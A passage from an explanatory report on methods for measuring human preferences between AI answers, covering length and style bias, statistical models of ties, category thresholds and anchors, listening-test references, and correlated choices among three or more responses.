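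Anand and colleagues then trained a program to predict the overall choice from the detailed answers. In languages it had not been trained on, it was right 86.1% of the time, and expressiveness and intelligibility mattered most to its predictions. They conclude that listeners apply stable criteria. A halo effect could produce the same result, because listeners who have just chosen a recording may favour it on every detail. The overall choice was locked before the detailed questions, so those questions couldn't change it, but the choice could still influence the detailed answers. No group answered in the reverse order, so the size of either effect is unknown.

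### Length, formatting and confidence

If people choose by overall impression, features that have little to do with accuracy can decide the result. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much several features contribute to users' choices. Judged accuracy had the largest effect, mostly because people avoided the least accurate answers. When two answers were judged equally accurate and one was a standard deviation longer, users chose the longer one 60% of the time.

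The same estimates show how much tastes vary. For a user with average tastes, adding a table raised an answer's chance of winning to 54%, yet 42% of users preferred the answer without one. About 46% disliked emoji. Users agreed more about length, and only 9% preferred shorter answers.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value with what they reward. Of all the features studied, length carried the most weight in participants' ratings, although the survey of their priorities didn't include it. Part of that weight seems to reflect a real preference. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, which we wouldn't expect if long answers simply impressed everyone. Also, 32% of participants praised detail, while 12% praised brevity.

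People don't always prefer longer answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found no noticeable difference in average length between the answers people preferred and rejected. A small AI model wrote all of those answers, which were limited to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Length probably matters more when one answer is a paragraph and the other fills a page.

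An answer's confidence is harder to measure than its length. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, who found that an assertive tone biased human feedback and that preference scores did not sufficiently reflect factual errors. This is more worrying than a preference for tables, because readers can see whether a table is useful but may be unable to tell whether a confident claim is true.

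### Correct for style or ask about something else?

Arena corrects for style statistically, using the added terms described earlier. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same method to the French site compar:IA, fitting the scores with and without these terms to see how the ranking changes.

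When votes are adjusted for answer length, a model's lead can depend heavily on the coefficient used. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a difference of 0.41 in log-odds, and A's answers are on average one standard deviation longer. The length coefficient that Arena published in 2024 was 0.249. If that is the effect of one standard deviation, subtracting it leaves A with 0.16, or 54% of votes between answers of equal length. *RSI Arena* estimated the coefficient from two stages of its own voting and got 0.169, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.394. The smaller estimate would leave A with 56% of votes, and the larger would leave the models level.

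A more basic difficulty is that the coefficient can mix the effect of length with the value of extra content. The software estimates the coefficient largely from votes in which a model's answer was longer or shorter than usual relative to its opponent's. If a model writes more when it has more to say, the correction takes away credit that the model earned. A single coefficient also can't be right for everyone when nearly half of users dislike a feature that the rest like. And the correction covers only measured features, so a confident tone isn't captured by Arena's terms for length and formatting.

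Asking people about accuracy avoids these assumptions only if they can check it. Otherwise they may rely on length and tone, which would bias their accuracy judgments too. An experimenter could test for this by showing people two answers with the same facts, one of them padded, and asking which is more accurate. A consistent preference for the padded answer would be a halo effect, in which length makes an answer seem more accurate. If the question were "which is better?", the same preference could be a matter of taste.

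### Forced choices and ties

Thurstone stated his law for experiments that allow only two answers, such as "heavier" or "lighter". A judge who sees no difference must guess. If the guess follows a faint impression, it provides information about a difference too small to report with confidence. If it follows a habit, such as choosing the option on the left, it adds bias. Thurstone's equation assumes that even the smallest perceived difference determines the answer, which he admitted was "probably not absolutely correct".

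Allowing ties spares people from guessing, but each person must then decide how small a difference counts as a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, most disagreements between human annotators arose when one called a tie and the other picked a winner, and they agreed well when both picked a winner. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Petrova and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over called a tie on task performance 39% of the time, against 32% for those under 35. Older participants may have noticed fewer differences or wanted a larger one before naming a winner, and we can't tell which from the tie rates alone.

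Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model include ties. In both, let d be the difference between the two scores, ui − uj. C. R. Rao's namesake P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge calls a tie whenever the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold, η:

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − η))

P(j wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + η))

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold and treats a tie as a third option with its own weight, ν:

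P(i wins) = e^(d/2) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(j wins) = e^(−d/2) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. Ties don't affect the odds of i winning rather than losing, in keeping with Luce's choice axiom.

Suppose response A gets 45% of the votes, response B gets 25%, and 30% are ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, the log-odds of a win for A, as opposed to a tie or a loss, are d − η, and those for B are −d − η. Here they are ln(45/55) = −0.20 and ln(25/75) = −1.10, so d = 0.45 and η = 0.65. In Davidson's model, d is the logarithm of the ratio of wins, ln(45/25) = 0.59, and ν is 30/√(45 × 25) = 0.89.

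The two values of d differ because the models define the scale differently, but the models predict similar votes. If the gap doubles and the tie parameter stays the same, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 56% wins, 26% ties and 18% losses for A, while Davidson's model predicts 55%, 28% and 17%.

### A tie as half a win

Arena has often used a simpler rule, in which each tie adds half a win to both sides. In the example, A then has 60% of the points, and the Bradley–Terry difference is ln(60/40), or 0.41. But very different votes can give the same total:

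| A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson | Rao–Kupper | Tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 30% / 25% | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 25% / 70% / 5% | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

In the lower row, A wins five times as often as it loses, but voters usually see no difference. The half-win rule gives the same score difference in both rows and can't predict how often people will call a tie.

In Davidson's model with a single ν, each item's wins plus half its ties, together with the total number of ties, contain all the information in the votes about the scores. Counting ties as half-wins therefore loses information only when the number of ties is discarded. This loss may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model collects more points per vote, but it matters to anyone who reads the score difference as a difference in quality or as the odds of a clear win.

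Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson tie models to 1.37 million Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties. The models fitted almost equally well, with average penalties per vote of 1.0095 for Rao–Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson. Both predicted the number of ties poorly when every pair of chatbots shared one tie parameter. Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each chatbot ten parameters of its own and combined these with its opponent's to set the pair's tie tendency.

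They describe this as improving the fit to ties by two orders of magnitude, but the gain on held-out data was smaller. The typical error in the number of ties per pair fell from 67 to 32 in the Rao–Kupper model and from 70 to 31 in Davidson's. With twenty parameters per chatbot, the fit to the training data was the best yet, but the held-out errors rose back to 66 and 73. How often a pair ties varies in ways that the score difference doesn't explain, and counting a tie as half a win discards that variation.

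Ties depend partly on the prompt. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, had an AI model grade 3,000 Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Votes on the easiest prompts were 37% more likely than other votes to be ties, and votes on the most objective prompts were 35% more likely. For example, two models that both know the capital of France are likely to tie on that question, even if one is much better at other tasks.

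Tang and colleagues then tried rating systems that update the scores after each vote, predicting each vote before using it. A tie normally pulls the two ratings together, much as half a win for each side does. Ignoring ties in the updates improved the predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the system, even though the predictions still had to include ties. Discarding the same number of votes at random did not improve them.

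They also report that the closeness of two models' ratings hardly affected the tie rate, and conclude that ties mostly don't mean equal ability. This finding is weaker evidence against the tie models than it seems, because Davidson's model also predicts a weak relation between closeness and ties when ties are common. With the ν from the example, it predicts ties in 31% of votes between equal models and 28% between models whose scores differ by 1.18, a relative drop of 11%. In the reported data, ties were 4% to 11% less likely among the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps than among the rest.

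### When both answers are bad

A tie doesn't show whether the voter found the two answers equally good or equally bad. A "both bad" option separates these cases by adding an absolute judgment to the comparison. Chen and colleagues describe this judgment with a threshold, r, the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below r and otherwise picks the better one.

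If two answers have scale values of 0 and 0.5, dispersions of 1 and no correlation, a lenient voter with a threshold of −0.5 rejects both 5% of the time, and a strict voter with a threshold of 0.5 rejects both 35% of the time. The better answer wins 64% of the lenient voter's remaining choices and 66% of the strict voter's. So the rejection rate depends mostly on the voter's standards, which barely affect how often the better answer wins. This fits the earlier finding that Arena's voters grew harsher without becoming worse at choosing, with their extra rejections replacing decisive votes rather than ties.

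Pooling "both bad" votes with ordinary ties mixes judgments about whether the outputs are good enough with judgments about which is better. As voters become stricter, they choose "both bad" more often, so the pooled tie rate rises. Counting each tie as half a win for each model then moves the models' scores closer together, even if nobody's preference between them has changed.

### Sorting into piles

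Ratings are absolute judgments, and psychologists compared them with choices long before anyone rated AI answers. In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, Kate Hevner (1930) had 370 students judge the same 20 handwriting specimens in three ways. Following Thurstone's first requirement, she told them to judge neatness and the uniformity of the slant and letter shapes, and to ignore any "character" they saw in the writing.

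In the method of equal-appearing intervals, an early form of category rating, the students sorted the 20 specimens, mixed with 52 others, into eleven piles from best to worst. Hevner used each specimen's median pile as its scale value. In the order of merit method, the students ranked the 20 specimens in a single row. In paired comparison, they chose the better specimen in each of the 190 possible pairs. Hevner counted how often students ranked each specimen above each of the others, then applied Case V to those counts and to the paired comparisons.

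The scales from ranking and paired comparison formed a straight line when plotted against each other, so they differed only in their units. The scale from sorting specimens into piles formed a curve when plotted against either one. Hevner noted an "end effect" in which judgments of extreme specimens bunch up on one side because nobody can place a specimen beyond the best or worst pile.

Hevner preferred the two methods that agreed, partly because she could check them for internal consistency. The scale values from paired comparisons reproduced the observed proportions with an average error of 0.024, and those from ranking with an average error of 0.012. She had no such test for sorting into piles. Her results are strong evidence that ranking can replace paired comparison for material like this, with much less work for the judges. They are weaker evidence against sorting into piles, because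 she used Case V to compute both of the scales that agreed, and an error in its assumptions would distort both in the same way. She also had no physical measure of good handwriting to show which scale was curved.

### How much better?

A choice between two outputs doesn't record how strongly the person preferred one to the other. Many annotation tasks therefore offer options such as "slightly better" and "much better". These ratings carry some information, since people in the small retest described earlier repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones.

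An analyst can extend Rao and Kupper's idea by treating the options as several thresholds on the perceived gap, but the thresholds vary from person to person. Suppose two judges perceive answers in the same way, with answer A half a dispersion better than B on average. If one judge says "much better" when the perceived gap exceeds 1.5 dispersions and the other when it exceeds 2.5, the first will say it of A 24% of the time and the second 8%. An analyst who converts the labels directly into numbers would wrongly conclude that the first judge has the stronger preference.

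*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares people's preferences for the same content as text and as audio. It recommends continuous ratings over yes-or-no choices because ratings preserve the strength of a preference. For example, people who listened to the answers used a narrower range of ratings to separate good answers from bad than people who read them, so a cut-off chosen for text would misclassify audio. The paper also argues that choices are especially prone to bias toward the recording heard last. This is a weaker reason, because an experimenter who varies the order can estimate a constant order bias and subtract it from choices too.

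The psychologist S. S. Stevens went further in the 1950s and asked people for ratios. In magnitude estimation, a listener might call the first tone 10 and then call one that seems twice as loud 20. Stevens found that the average answers followed a power law:

sensation = k · (intensity)^n

For loudness, n is about 0.3, so a tenfold increase in sound intensity roughly doubles the loudness. Under Fechner's law, each tenfold increase would instead add the same amount of loudness. The method has no top category where judgments can bunch up, and the numbers supposedly show how many times stronger one sensation is than another.

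Critics doubted that people use numbers so literally. People favour round numbers, and the number given to the first item influences the numbers they give to later ones. They are also prone to contraction and range equalizing, two of the biases in Poulton's list. Range equalizing changes the exponent n. In the extreme case, someone who always uses numbers from 1 to 100 would produce an n of 0.5 if the strongest stimulus were 10,000 times as intense as the weakest, and 0.4 if it were 100,000 times as intense.

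With tones, an experimenter can detect a judge's habits with numbers by changing the range and refitting the curve against a physical measure. AI answers have no such measure, so it would be hard to tell those habits from the quality of the answers. The 0-to-100 ratings in PRISM-X are also subject to the end effect, because they have a top and a bottom like Hevner's piles.

### The same answers rated and compared

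Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons give the same preferences for AI answers. They collected ratings of single answers from 1 to 7 and comparisons of the same answers in pairs, in which people could call the two equal. They counted a higher rating as a preference for that answer. The two methods produced the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs, which Bansal and colleagues present as a serious inconsistency in human feedback.

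Most of the mismatches involved ties:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one format gave a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time. Ratings produced more ties (41%, against 31% for comparisons), which is unsurprising because about four in five answers scored above 4, where only three scores were available.

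Much of the remaining inconsistency could be ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. The two figures are only roughly comparable because combined verdicts are steadier than single ones, but 40.6% on its own makes the format seem to matter much more than it does.

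More recent human evidence supports the same conclusion. The match between rankings and ratings is about 78% in PRISM-X, compared with 66% in Bansal and colleagues' data. A higher match is expected in PRISM-X because the same person gives both answers after a whole conversation.

The format can still affect which AI system seems best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Human judges then evaluated these answers against those of an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, those picked by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and unselected answers won 33.9%. When people rated the answers instead, the two reward models improved the win rate by nearly equal amounts, 4.3 and 5.0 percentage points.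 With 553 prompts, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that the comparison-trained model's advantage depends on the test format, but it doesn't show that each format favours the model trained on it.

These studies don't show which format is more valid, because they had no outside criterion, such as whether an answer was correct. Researchers could collect both kinds of judgment on answers to questions with known solutions and see which better predicts the correct answers. The nearest test used AI judges instead of people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues took answers that four judge models had rejected and rewrote them to be wordier, more flattering or more confident in tone. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing pairs and in 9% when scoring each answer separately.

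In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used an objective criterion by telling the judges to assess only whether an answer followed three formatting instructions. When both answers followed all three, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Comparison seems to have drawn the judges' attention to differences they had been told to ignore. But a judge that gave every answer the same score would get a perfect result on this test, so scoring may have done better partly because a seven-point scale is too coarse to register small differences, whether or not they matter.

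## Fixed references and sets of three or more

Votes on isolated pairs don't show how much opinions of one response vary (their dispersion) or how impressions of different responses are correlated. Researchers can learn about dispersion by asking people to judge a response against a fixed standard, or anchor, and about correlations by showing people three or more responses at once.

### From piles to thresholds

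Hevner's students sorted handwriting into eleven piles, and her analysis treated the piles as equally spaced. Thurstone devised a method that doesn't assume equal spacing, and Milton Saffir described it in 1937. In this method, called successive intervals or successive categories, judges still sort items into ordered categories, but the analyst works out the boundaries between categories from the results.

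Warren Torgerson put the method into a general form in 1958, the law of categorical judgment. It is Thurstone's law with a category boundary in place of the second stimulus:

Si − tg = xig · √(σi² + σg² − 2rσiσg)

Here tg is the average position of boundary g, σg is its dispersion, r is the correlation between the item's position and the boundary's, and xig is the normal deviate of the share of judgments that place item i above the boundary. If the boundaries never move, σg is zero and the square root is the item's dispersion. In *The Law of Comparative Judgment in the Successive Intervals and Graphic Rating Scale Methods*, Rimoldi and Hormaeche gave a procedure for estimating the scale values, dispersions and boundaries together. The analyst can then compare the proportions these estimates predict with the observed ones.

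Psychologists' long-accepted equation for the law can produce negative probabilities when boundaries vary by different amounts, as Rosner and Kochanski (2009) pointed out in *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)*. Suppose an item has a scale value of 0 and a dispersion of 1. One boundary stays at 1.0, and the next averages 1.2 but has a dispersion of 2. With no correlation, the equation puts the item below the first boundary 84% of the time and below the second 70% of the time, which leaves −14% for the category between them. Rosner and Kochanski derived a corrected equation, though the problem doesn't arise when the boundaries are fixed.

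### Two thresholds, two unknowns

Fang and colleagues use a simple version with two fixed thresholds. Suppose people say whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Let τ1 and τ2 be the positions of those thresholds, m the response's average position and s its dispersion. The shares of judges who place the response above each threshold are

q1 = Φ((m − τ1) / s)

q2 = Φ((m − τ2) / s)

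Converting the shares to normal deviates, z1 and z2, gives m − τ1 = s·z1 and m − τ2 = s·z2. Subtracting one equation from the other removes m, so

s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2)

m = τ1 + s·z1

Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1, 84% of judges call the response acceptable, and 31% call it excellent. The normal deviates are about 1.0 and −0.5. The dispersion is therefore 2/1.5 = 1.33, and the mean is −1 + 1.33 = 0.33.

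If 98% of judges call a second response acceptable and 16% call it excellent, its normal deviates are about 2 and −1, so its mean is also 0.33 but its dispersion is only 0.67. People comparing the two responses directly would choose each half the time, and no number of votes on that pair would show that opinions of the first vary twice as much as opinions of the second.

The estimates are fairly rough for small panels. With 100 judges, the 95% interval for the dispersion of 1.33 runs from about 1.1 to 1.7. Checking the bell curve assumption requires a third threshold, because a curve with two unknowns can always fit two shares. If 10.6% of judges place the first response above a higher threshold, "outstanding", that threshold must lie at 2.0, and only 0.6% should place the second response above it. If 5% do, something is wrong with the model.

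### Which ambiguity matters

Fang and colleagues introduce anchors to fix the scale's origin and unit, which comparisons alone don't determine. Thurstone set both by convention. An analyst could do the same without anchors by giving one response a mean of 0 and a dispersion of 1. Changing the origin and unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the order of the responses or the ratios between their dispersions.

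Not knowing the relative dispersions is a bigger problem, because they can determine which of two responses ranks higher. Estimating them from comparisons takes at least four responses to the same prompt, while two thresholds are enough to estimate the dispersion of a single response without comparing it to another. Thresholds can also put responses to different prompts on one scale, if judges mean the same thing by "excellent" for a poem as for tax advice.

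Anchors weakened the correlation between a Gaussian reward model's estimated averages and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the anchors supplied missing information. The anchors probably did, but that information was probably about relative dispersions, which the votes contained too little information to estimate. It was not the scale's origin or unit, since changing either leaves a correlation unchanged.

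### Anchor labels from machines

The study's four datasets had no human threshold judgments, so Fang and colleagues generated them with AI. A reward model called Skywork or one of two DeepSeek models acting as a judge scored each response once. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores, so the label showed whether a response was in the bottom quarter, the middle half or the top quarter.

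For the smallest model they trained, with about a billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench was as follows. The last column gives the range across the three sources of labels:

| Training data | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

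Anchors helped most on MultiPref, where the models without them did worse than guessing. On the other benchmark, PPE-P, the best anchored model beat the better of the two models without anchors by at most 1.2 points. An eight-billion-parameter model gained less. Anchors raised its RewardBench accuracy from 78.3% to between 80.7% and 83.1% after training on MultiPref, and made almost no difference after training on HelpSteer2.

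Dispersion may explain little of the gains. Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so a model trained on its labels may have learned to recognize quality from a better judge. A fairer control would train a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels.

The labels also don't match the derivation, which needs the share of judges who place a response above each threshold, because each response had only one verdict from one machine. A large estimated dispersion might mean only that this verdict was hard for the network to predict, even if people would agree about the response. The comparisons in PersonalLLM were also artificial, with ten reward models in place of human voters.

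Fang and colleagues also ran a simulation with known averages and dispersions, and the anchored model recovered both. It kept its advantage over the plain Gaussian model even when they corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels. The method therefore works when its assumptions hold, but the simulation doesn't test whether people's thresholds are steady enough to satisfy them.

### Judges with different standards

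One judge's "excellent" may be another's "acceptable". If a threshold's position varies between judges with standard deviation σt, the share above it becomes

Φ((m − τ) / √(s² + σt²))

If judges' thresholds vary but an analyst assumes they are fixed, the analyst will mistake the combined dispersion, √(response dispersion² + threshold dispersion²), for the response's own. Suppose two responses have dispersions of 0.5 and 1.0, and the judges' thresholds have a dispersion of 1.0. The estimates will be 1.12 and 1.41, so the second response will look only about a quarter more ambiguous than the first when it is twice as ambiguous. Comparisons between responses avoid this problem because a judge's strictness applies equally to both responses and cancels out.

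The same judges need to grade many responses before researchers can tell whether a disagreement comes from a strict judge or an ambiguous response. A strict judge grades everything lower than the other judges do, whereas an ambiguous response gets different grades from judges who agree about most other responses.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, take the order of the items from people's comparisons and the spacing from a predictive model. They avoid human thresholds because a lenient expert and a strict novice may agree on which item is better but give very different scores. If people rank three items A, B, C from worst to best and the model scores them 3, 5 and 4, the method replaces the 5 and 4 with their average, giving 3, 4.5 and 4.5. This is the smallest change, in squared error, that makes the scores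 consistent with the human order.

The method suits tasks that have a true answer nobody can observe before it is needed, such as estimating how much work a delivery route will take. For AI responses, the model rather than the judges would determine the distances on the scale, and the method would not estimate the dispersion of any response.

Standards can also drift, as they did on Arena, where voters became quicker to reject both answers. Suppose both thresholds in the earlier example rise by 0.3. The shares for the first response fall from 84% and 31% to 78% and 23%. An analyst who still places the thresholds at −1 and 1 will estimate the response's mean at 0.03 instead of 0.33, with the same dispersion. If only the upper threshold rises, by 0.5, the estimated dispersion falls as well, from 1.33 to 1.07.

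A fixed reference response can show whether a threshold has drifted. If the reference's mean m and dispersion s are known, the threshold's current position is m − s·z, where z is the standard normal deviate for the latest share of judges who place the reference above the threshold. Researchers would need to include the same few references in every session.

### Hidden references in listening tests

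Audio engineers have long done something similar. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), a standard from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a test called MUSHRA ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"). Listeners hear a high-quality original, labelled as the reference, and rate several processed versions of it from 0 to 100, along with an unlabelled copy of the original and at least two deliberately degraded versions, called anchors. The two standard anchors omit all sound above 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz, respectively.

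The hidden items stabilize how listeners use the scale and help identify unreliable listeners. Under the ITU rules, an experimenter should exclude anyone who rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the test items, or who rates the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15% of them. The grading scale comes from the ITU's standard for television pictures, which includes a test where viewers rate an original picture and a processed one without knowing which is which.

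A reference can also distort the ratings, especially if it is labelled as the standard for good quality. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners, who judged three systems that generate speech in Hindi or Tamil. In the standard test, the human recordings averaged 84 in Hindi and 85 in Tamil, while the best systems averaged 68 and 71. But when 15 listeners per language compared each system with the human recordings without knowing which was which, the gaps almost disappeared. On a scale from −3 to 3, the best-rated Hindi system scored −0.10 against the human voice, and the best Tamil system scored +0.24, slightly better than the human.

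Varadhan and colleagues suggest that listeners in the standard test marked speech down for differing from the labelled recording, even when it sounded just as natural. They recommend keeping the human recording in the test but leaving it unlabelled. Their data also raise a problem for the exclusion rule. If the hidden reference averages about 84, many listeners must often rate it below 90, and excluding them would leave mainly those who favour the reference.

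The degraded anchors' scores were also unpredictable. The Tamil anchor averaged 20, but a different anchor used for Hindi averaged 71 and outscored all three systems. The ITU warns that anchors can affect results and recommends using anchors with the same kinds of faults as the systems under test.

Anchors also don't remove range effects. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the number of good and bad samples in the test, even though the anchors stayed the same. Researchers who include reference answers in a study of AI responses should therefore keep the mix of other responses similar across sessions. They should also leave the references unlabelled, because people may otherwise judge an original answer by how closely it resembles the reference.

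### Why pairs cannot show how impressions move together

Listeners in a MUSHRA test can switch between several recordings on one page, which takes fewer trials than playing every pair. Larger sets also provide information that paired comparisons cannot, no matter how many there are.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied the general form of Thurstone's law, where impressions are normally distributed with any dispersions and correlations. They proved that with three or more items, infinitely many combinations of averages, dispersions and correlations produce the same results for every pair, even after the analyst fixes the origin and unit.

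An analyst can't tell from pairwise shares alone how closely related three responses are. If the responses are equally good on average, every pair splits 50–50, whether two of them are near-copies or all three are unrelated. If their averages differ, the three pairs still give only three shares, but there are four unknowns. Two are distances between averages, and two are standard deviations of the gaps between responses, since the third gap's standard deviation can serve as the unit.

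Choices among three responses can fill the hole. Suppose A and A′ are near-copies, B is different, and all three have the same average and a dispersion of 1. If impressions of A and A′ have a correlation of r, and neither is correlated with B, the chance that B seems best is

P(B is best) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2) / 2π

with the angle in radians. When r is 0, each response wins a third of the time. When r is 0.8, B wins 43% and the near-copies win about 29% each. When r is 1, A and A′ always seem equally good, so B wins half the time and the copies share the rest, as in Debreu's example of the two symphony recordings. Reading the formula backwards converts B's share into a correlation.

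Arena votes imply a correlation of 0.47 for two versions of one model, which would give B a 38% share. An experimenter would need about 770 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that share from one third.

### How the proof works

The general proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues starts from the shares of people who would rank three responses in each of the six possible orders. Nobody has to collect full rankings to get these. If j beats k but is not the best of the three, then i must be first, so

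P(i, then j, then k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is best of three)

Votes on pairs and best-of-three choices together therefore give all six shares. With only three responses, best-of-three choices alone would not be enough, because they provide two independent shares for four unknowns.

The gaps between three responses in each judgment can be drawn as a point on a plane, which three lines divide into six slices, one for each ranking. The pairwise shares determine how far the centre of the scatter lies from each line, measured in standard deviations. The share of judgments in a slice then determines how strongly two of the gaps are correlated, because more strongly correlated gaps fall on the same side more often. For larger sets, the proof takes the responses three at a time and uses the gap for the pair that two overlapping triples have in common to put both triples on the same unit.

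This recovers how much the gaps vary relative to one another, which isn't quite the same as recovering Thurstone's correlations. Suppose A, A′ and B are all uncorrelated, but B has a dispersion of 3 and the others 1. B again wins 43% of three-way choices. Every gap varies √5 times as much as it did when A and A′ had a correlation of 0.8, so all the choice probabilities are identical. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues acknowledge that adding the same random fluctuation to every item changes no choices, and they fix that fluctuation by convention. This is enough to predict any choice, but it doesn't show whether B wins because it is unusual or because it is ambiguous. Threshold judgments of each response could help to settle that.

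### How many judgments, and what they gain

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also proved limits on how much data these estimates need. The number of three-way judgments has to grow with the square of the number of items, and halving the permitted error requires four times as many judgments. If the average variance is 1, their lower bound requires each pair of items to appear together in about 300 judgments to guarantee with 95% confidence that every estimated variance and covariance is off by less than 0.0125. Five responses to one prompt would need at least 1,000 three-way judgments, and 100 responses would need nearly half a million.

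Their method is guaranteed to succeed with a number of judgments that grows no faster than these limits, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as every ranking is reasonably common. The guarantee is much weaker when some rankings are rare. If the rarest ranking of any three items occurs 5% of the time rather than 10%, the number of judgments that guarantees success rises by a factor of 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. This is a worst-case bound, and the method probably needs far fewer judgments in practice. Still, it's a reason to leave out a response that almost everyone puts last, because rankings that place it higher will be rare.

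In the experiments, models used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items that person preferred. In a simulation with equal averages and one set of strong correlations, a model fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. Models fitted to pairs were right about half the time, whether or not they included correlations.

Gains were much smaller for real preferences about sushi, jokes and films. For one set of ten kinds of sushi, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three choices and 66% with the multi-item version of the Bradley–Terry model. Both models reached 61% for jokes, and their accuracy was almost the same for films. In these data most people like the same things, so averages predict most choices. The correlations were still believable. People who liked *Spider-Man* tended to like its sequel, and people who liked *Memento* tended to dislike *Pearl Harbor*.

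The estimated correlations can also matter when choosing a set of items. A restaurant that used the model without correlations to pick just two kinds of sushi would offer tuna and fatty tuna, which appeal to much the same people. With the model that includes correlations, it would replace the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people more but pleases many who don't care for tuna. A developer who offers users two answers to choose from faces the same problem.

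None of these experiments used AI responses. They also did not test how people choose among three options shown together, because Cherapanamjeri and colleagues derived the three-way choices from ratings and longer rankings.

### Rankings and best–worst choices

A person who reads several answers can do more than name the best. In best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere devised in 1987, people pick the best and the worst item of a set. If A is the best of four answers and D the worst, the only pair left unsettled is B and C. A full ranking settles every pair:

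| Task | Answers to read | Pairs settled | Pairs settled per answer read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best of three | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Rank three | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Rank four | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Best and worst of five | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Rank five | 5 | 10 | 2 |

To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine answers to a prompt in 2022. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

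The table overstates the gain because the pairs are not independent. If a reader overlooks a mistake in one answer, that answer may wrongly beat every other answer in the set. For n answers of nearly equal quality, one full ranking is only 3/(n + 1) times as informative about their win rates as a separate judgment of every pair. The six pairs from a ranking of four are therefore worth about 3.6 independent comparisons, and the ten from a ranking of five are worth 5. That is still 0.9 or 1 comparison per answer read, about twice as many as when people read two new answers for each comparison. But an analyst who treats the pairs as independent will be too confident in the scores. OpenAI's researchers found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs from different rankings together, so they kept all the pairs from one ranking in the same training step.

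A ranking also hides circular preferences, because the reader has to contradict at least one of them to put the answers in order. Rankings are therefore a poor way to test whether a single scale fits, though they estimate one efficiently.

Most evidence that these formats are reliable comes from short or simple items. Hevner's rankings of handwriting agreed closely with her paired comparisons. In 2017 Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best–worst choices with ratings as ways to measure how positive or negative words and phrases were, and the best–worst scores were more repeatable for the same number of annotations. Their study supports best–worst scaling over ratings but doesn't compare it with choices between two items. A phrase takes a second to read, but four 500-word AI answers take most readers about eight minutes. By the fourth, some readers will have forgotten details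 of the first or begun to skim.

People may also use different standards to choose the best and the worst item in a set. A reader might pick the best answer for its insight and the worst for a factual error. The analyst would then need to check that the best and worst choices give the same scale before combining them.

### What a third answer may do to the vote

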